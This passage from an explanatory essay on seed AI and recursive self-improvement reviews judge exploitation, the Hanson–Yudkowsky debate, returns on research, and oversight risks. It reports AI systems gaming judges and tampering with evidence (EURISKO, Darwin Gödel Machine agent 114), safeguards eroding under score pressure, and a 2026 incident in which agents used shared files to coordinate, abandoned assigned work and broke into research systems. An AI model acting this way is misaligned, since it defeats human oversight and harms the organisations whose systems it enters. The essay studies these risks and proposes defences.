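The errors discussed so far don't depend on what the agent does, but errors get worse when the system keeps whatever the judge scores highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that rewrote prompts to raise a judge's score on work such as contract analysis and code review. Over several months in production, the evaluation failed in eleven distinct ways, including biased judges, faulty scoring software, wrong answer keys, and an optimizer that exploited all of these flaws.

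In one example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a language-model judge gave a software package 4 out of 5 and praised its conventional naming, while a human reviewer gave it 2. The model judges tended to reward tidy code and overlook what it would do when it ran. Because this bias is consistent, a loop that keeps high-scoring versions will accumulate tidy code with runtime problems.

*Checking the Checkers* describes the same process in model training. Under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited points that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%, but there was no such trend under a strong judge. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, the models in training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps.

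A self-training loop can appear to make steady progress while the agent learns nothing. In an experiment on grade-school maths, Qwen3 models trained on problems they set themselves, with a language model as judge. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The difference showed only on a separate set of problems with known answers, which the judge never saw.

### Checks that do not depend on the judge's opinion

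Before deployment, an operator can measure how often a judge passes failures. *The Blind Curator* proposes giving the judge work with deliberate defects and counting how much of it the judge passes. If a judge passes 25 of 100 reports with refunds wrongly listed as duplicates, the 30% skill from the refund example would stay in the library. The audit takes little effort, but it covers only the kinds of defect that someone thought to plant.

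Adding more judges helped little in the maths experiment, where a strict panel of three still accepted 55% of the errors. Making the judge work out its own answer before using the model's worked much better. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, and the false progress did not appear when the researchers trained with this judge.

The remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) describes the same limit in judges that decide, without an answer key, which edits to a skill to accept. It concluded that a judge's ability to evaluate answers is bounded by its ability to solve the task. This seriously restricts a self-improving agent, which most needs a judge for tasks it cannot yet do.

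Ordinary code can do some of the checking, and Wahi argues for such deterministic guardrails. For the duplicate-payment report, a short program could reject any list that includes a row marked R, however well written the report is. Breaking a judgement into parts can also help. *Checking the Checkers* cites a judge with a checklist that was less accurate than specialized graders on a standard benchmark but produced better models when used in training. It also describes an auditing agent that inspected training runs and flagged all six in which the model had exploited its judge.

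In *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator improves along with the skills, whereas MetaRSI keeps its evaluator fixed. The system searches for combinations of small detectors, each for one kind of fault, that agree with ten reference items. People can read the resulting measure, unlike the internal reasoning of a model used as a judge. A second set of reference items, kept out of the search, tests whether the measure also works on items it was not fitted to. Ten items is a small sample, so if none of them contained a refund, the search would have no direct evidence favouring a refund detector, and the skill that explains refunds could look useless.

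## Critiques of the seed AI idea and the replies to them

None of the self-improving agents of 2025 and 2026 has kept improving indefinitely. This is only weak evidence against seed AI, since most of them had short runs, small budgets and a fixed underlying language model. Critics of seed AI expect the gains to run out even without these limits, and most of their arguments predate the agents. The central dispute is between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who debated it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008.

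### Hanson's case: ability has many small parts

In his exchange of posts with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to develop them in private until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He noted that tools already help to improve other tools throughout an economy, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three such bursts in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

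Hanson's real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that a tool needs both a few key ideas and "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

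If ability works like this, a seed AI could have excellent operators for making other operators and still lack most of the small ones that real tasks require. Hanson also listed conditions that keep competitors close together, such as information leaks, shared standards, and products whose quality depends on many small choices.

### Yudkowsky's case: feedback on the improver

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. The mouse made the team quicker at some tasks but did not change their brains, whereas a seed AI would improve the system that produces its next improvements. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of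 people with tools.

Later in the debate, Yudkowsky used computer chips to explain the difference. Suppose engineers need 18 months to double the speed of a chip. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5 months, as long as each doubling required the same amount of thought. For the same reason, he thought economic history was a poor guide to seed AI.

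The example leaves out the factories and tests that chip design also depends on, and these would not speed up with the engineers. This is close to Hanson's point about many parts. So the disagreement is partly about how much of the improvement work happens inside the improver.

### What each made of EURISKO

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. He was confident that it had stalled because its changes to itself came from blind variation or simple rules, so each improvement led to too few others. It lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search.

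Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was ignoring Lenat's own conclusion that programs like EURISKO learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Lenat had started Cyc to supply the missing knowledge by hand. Hanson found this reasonable, and thought that anyone who admired EURISKO so much should take Lenat's lesson seriously.

EURISKO's record fits both accounts. It was slow to write useful heuristics, and it needed a lot of hand-entered knowledge for each new field. Language models have since acquired the broad knowledge that Lenat thought necessary, but they learned it from text through a general training method rather than from facts entered by hand. An enormous community wrote that text, which supports Hanson's view. His view is harder to reconcile with the fact that one fairly simple method could absorb so much of it.

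AI companies also still rely on outside contributions. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes how they train models on public code, work records licensed from businesses, and practice tasks built with experts. But the companies try to prevent the leaks that Hanson expected would keep competitors level. When Anthropic let an outside evaluator study its research this year, it removed details that could have helped other developers.

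### Hall: can a small core be enough?

Hall (2007) asked in *Self-improving AI* whether a program that reaches some level of ability can improve itself without limit. He called this universality, by analogy with a universal computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory. If a small core of operators were universal, programmers would need to write only that core.

Hall gives three arguments against the seed AI idea. First, chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Second, every learning program up to that point, including AM and EURISKO, had stopped improving at a disappointing level. Third, any learner needs assumptions about what it is likely to find. Strong assumptions make it fast but narrow, while weak ones leave it too slow for problems of any significant size.

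Hall answered all three by pointing to the scientific community. A single researcher can get stuck with the wrong assumptions, but other researchers hold different ones, and over time the community finds some that work. He saw no upper bound on what science can learn. He argued that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates a scientific community, and that this machine would be universal.

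There may be a bound even if none is visible. Science also has a constant supply of new observations, which a program working only on its own code would lack. Hall also gives up the idea of a small core in his answer. He thought the average person might fall just short of universality, so runaway improvement would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. For this reason, he expected growth to be slower than others feared.

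He also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", which was wrong, since AI learned to program early. Large communities of AIs now exist too. Sunehag recounts that in September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours and proved that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive plays part of the role of such a community on a small scale, because it keeps agents with different approaches available after one takes the lead.

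### Yampolskiy: limits from physics and information

Yampolskiy reviewed the limits on self-improving software in 2015. Some come from physics, since a computer of a given size and energy supply can store and process only a limited amount of information. These physical limits are real, but they don't show how far short of them a given system will stop improving.

Another limit is that a seed AI that receives no input learns almost nothing, measured in bits of information. If a program runs for *n* steps without input, anyone can reproduce its final state from the original program and the number *n*. The final state therefore contains at most about log₂ *n* more bits of information than the original, or about 40 bits after a trillion steps.

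A good reply from Sunehag's framework is that the measure of information leaves out computational work. A chess endgame table lists the result of every position with only a few pieces left. The rules of chess determine every result, so the table contains almost no new information, but building it takes a great deal of computation that a player with the table does not have to repeat. PRODIGY's control rules likewise made it faster without adding knowledge. A practical seed AI would also not be sealed, because every test it runs on the outside world gives it input.

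Seed AI is also limited because no program can determine what every possible program will do. A seed AI could avoid this problem by accepting only changes it can check, as the Gödel machine does, but it would then have to reject many good ones.

### Thorstad and the returns on reinvestment

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find, so a self-improving system would need ever more effort for each gain. Part of his evidence is a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity was falling across many industries. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

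Yudkowsky took up the same problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report reprinted with the debate. He asks how much intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. The answer depends on whether the difficulty of further improvements grows faster than the system's ability to make them.

Suppose a system does one unit of research a month and needs 12 units to double its ability. The table compares a case in which each doubling takes three times as much research as the last with one in which it takes one and a half times as much.

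| Doubling | Research per month | Cost if it triples | Time taken | Cost if it rises by half | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 12 | 12 months | 12 | 12 months |
| Second | 2 | 36 | 18 months | 18 | 9 months |
| Third | 4 | 108 | 27 months | 27 | 6.8 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 324 | 40.5 months | 40.5 | 5.1 months |

When costs triple, the return on a month of the system's work falls. The system keeps improving, but the four doublings take more than eight years. When costs rise by half, the return on a month's work grows, and the four doublings take less than three years. If that pattern continued, the system would complete infinitely many doublings by month 48, so something else would have to stop it first. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but the return falls only if the cost more than doubles each time ability doubles.

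Chips doubled about 21 times over the period Bloom's figures cover, at one doubling every two years, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. If the researchers had doubled in speed each time, as in Yudkowsky's example, each doubling would have taken 57% as long as the last.

This does not answer Thorstad's second argument, that progress depends on several inputs and the slowest necessary one limits the overall speed. Faster researchers would soon have had to wait for factories.

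A badly kept stock can also turn rising returns into falling ones. Suppose useless operators mean that each doubling takes 2.25 times as much work as the last, instead of 1.5 times. Growth then slows. Sunehag gives an example of how this can happen. A component saves one unit of work on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing on the others. Over 1,000 tasks it saves 10 units, but if keeping it takes 0.05 units per task, it uses 50.

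Data on these returns are scarce. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A single estimate can't show how quickly the improvements are getting harder, but a series of estimates over time would.

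### Neural networks do not edit their own source code

Yudkowsky first described seed AI as a system that reads and rewrites its own code. A fair objection to this design is that a language model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, billions of numbers set by training, and no model can read and improve those weights the way a programmer improves a program.

The best reply is that the self-improvement loop can go through training. An AI can write training code, prepare data and run experiments to produce a new model with different weights. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached this point.

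Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. These figures depend on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating them as speedups of real training, but they do show rapid progress at one part of building a model.

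A round of improvement that requires training is slower than one that only edits a file. Training also makes the stock of tools harder to inspect and prune, as with the skills that MetaRSI trains into a model.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by four. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

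The figures can differ so much because faster coding doesn't shorten the rest of a project. If a project takes five weeks of coding and five weeks of waiting for experiments, coding eight times faster cuts it from 10 weeks to 5.6, and even instant coding could not cut it below five. This calculation assumes that researchers keep working in the same way, but they can switch to projects that need more code and less of everything else. Kwa argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' productivity. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

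OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its coding agents affect research. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

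Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step and asked models for an alternative. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A Claude model judged both comparisons, so its biases may have affected the results.

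### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 to estimate how quickly the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

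The public evidence is mainly an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 1.4 times as fast when models from all developers are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

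Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must multiply researchers' labour to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays the same, the pace of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so AI must multiply labour by four to nine. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a multiplier of about twelve.

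Getting twice the progress from ten times the labour is the kind of diminishing return that Thorstad describes, yet progress has still accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other material.

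METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Its measurements therefore describe a company of people and AI systems that improves its models faster than before. Finding out whether the AI is getting better at improving itself requires a different test.

### The recursive gain test

Sunehag proposes that a round of improvement shows "recursive gain" if it meets two conditions. First, the old system must have helped to produce the new one, which researchers can check by changing part of the old system and seeing whether the new one comes out differently. Second, the new system must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work and information. Under this definition, recursive self-improvement is an unbroken chain of such rounds.

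The test measures each improvement relative to the system that produced it, because a fixed target can become easier to reach while the next step gets harder. Suppose a model needs 100 hours of computation to make its successor 5% more efficient. If the successor needs only 80 hours to gain another 5%, that is a recursive gain. If it needs 120 hours but the company now has twice as many computers, the improvement still arrives sooner, but there is no recursive gain.

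The answer also depends on whose work researchers count. The table gives invented figures for an equally large improvement with an old model and with a new one. Each day, the company can supply 100 hours of researchers' time and 500,000 hours of computing, and the two kinds of work can overlap completely.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | 1,000 hours (10 days) | 200 hours (2 days) |
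| Computing | 1 million hours (2 days) | 3 million hours (6 days) |
| Time until the improvement is ready | 10 days | 6 days |

The new model saves the researchers' time and makes the improvement ready sooner, but it triples the computing needed. It has made the researchers more productive, but it is no better at improvement when measured by the computing used. Computing is now also the bottleneck, so saving more of the researchers' time would not shorten the project further.

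Published evidence from the labs mostly concerns the pace of progress and the effort people save. Anthropic's speedup test comes closer to testing the seed AI idea because it measures skill at one kind of AI improvement, but every model starts from the same code instead of trying to improve the system that produced it. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers more direct evidence on a small scale. Its edits produced working new agents more often when agents edited themselves than when the first agent made all the edits. A full test would also need to give earlier and later agents the same amount of computation.

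### A system that outgrows inspection

The case for worrying about seed AI requires only that a system change faster than people can check it, not that it grow infinitely. Anthropic already reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 changes a day and a system makes 4,000. If one change in 10,000 weakens a safeguard, such a change gets through unreviewed about every three days.

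Such changes need not be deliberate. Safeguards take time and block some ways of scoring well, so selecting for speed or scores can favor dropping them. EURISKO's H59 and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 both got high scores by tampering with the evidence, and neither had a broader plan.

Flaws can also pass from one version to the next. If each new version has a 99% chance of preserving a safeguard, the chance that it survives 100 versions is about 37%. A system's aims can be lost in the same way. Anthropic warns that rare cases of misalignment in current models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. By then the system may also be the main judge of its own work, so its reports would be weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

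One reply is that better AI also improves inspection. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they reached users. AI models might also discover new ways to keep their successors safe. But Anthropic's reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of those bugs, and a reviewer built from the same model as the system it checks may miss the same faults.

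Hanson's and Hall's arguments suggest another reply, that people will have time to notice and correct problems if progress requires many contributors and slow experiments. The evidence from 2026 is not very reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to set mandatory safety rules.

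### What pruning and archiving could do about it

Pruning gives inspectors less to read, and archiving lets them compare versions and return to earlier ones. Suppose version 60 of a system ignores a safeguard that version 1 obeyed. If the archive holds every version and the safeguard stayed broken once it failed, inspectors can find the change that broke it in about six tests by testing the middle version and halving the range each time.

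Restoring an earlier version works only if somebody notices the problem and has a test for it. A flaw that appears only in rare situations could be in every stored version. For a language model, the archive contains weights that nobody can read, so people can use it to restore old behaviour but not to explain it.

Pruning can do harm if it follows the wrong measure. For example, if operators are judged by how often they run, a rarely used safeguard such as a robot's emergency stop can look useless. People would have to keep any list of operators exempt from pruning where the system cannot edit it.

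An archive can also carry unwanted aims forward. Sunehag describes an incident that OpenAI and independent investigators reported in August 2026. Agents in hundreds of separate runs had used shared files as message boards, leaving findings and tasks for later agents. Some of those agents abandoned their assigned work to join collective projects, and the episode led to break-ins at OpenAI's research systems and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Restricting who can write to an archive would reduce this risk, but restoring an earlier version of a system does not undo what it has already done outside its own computers.
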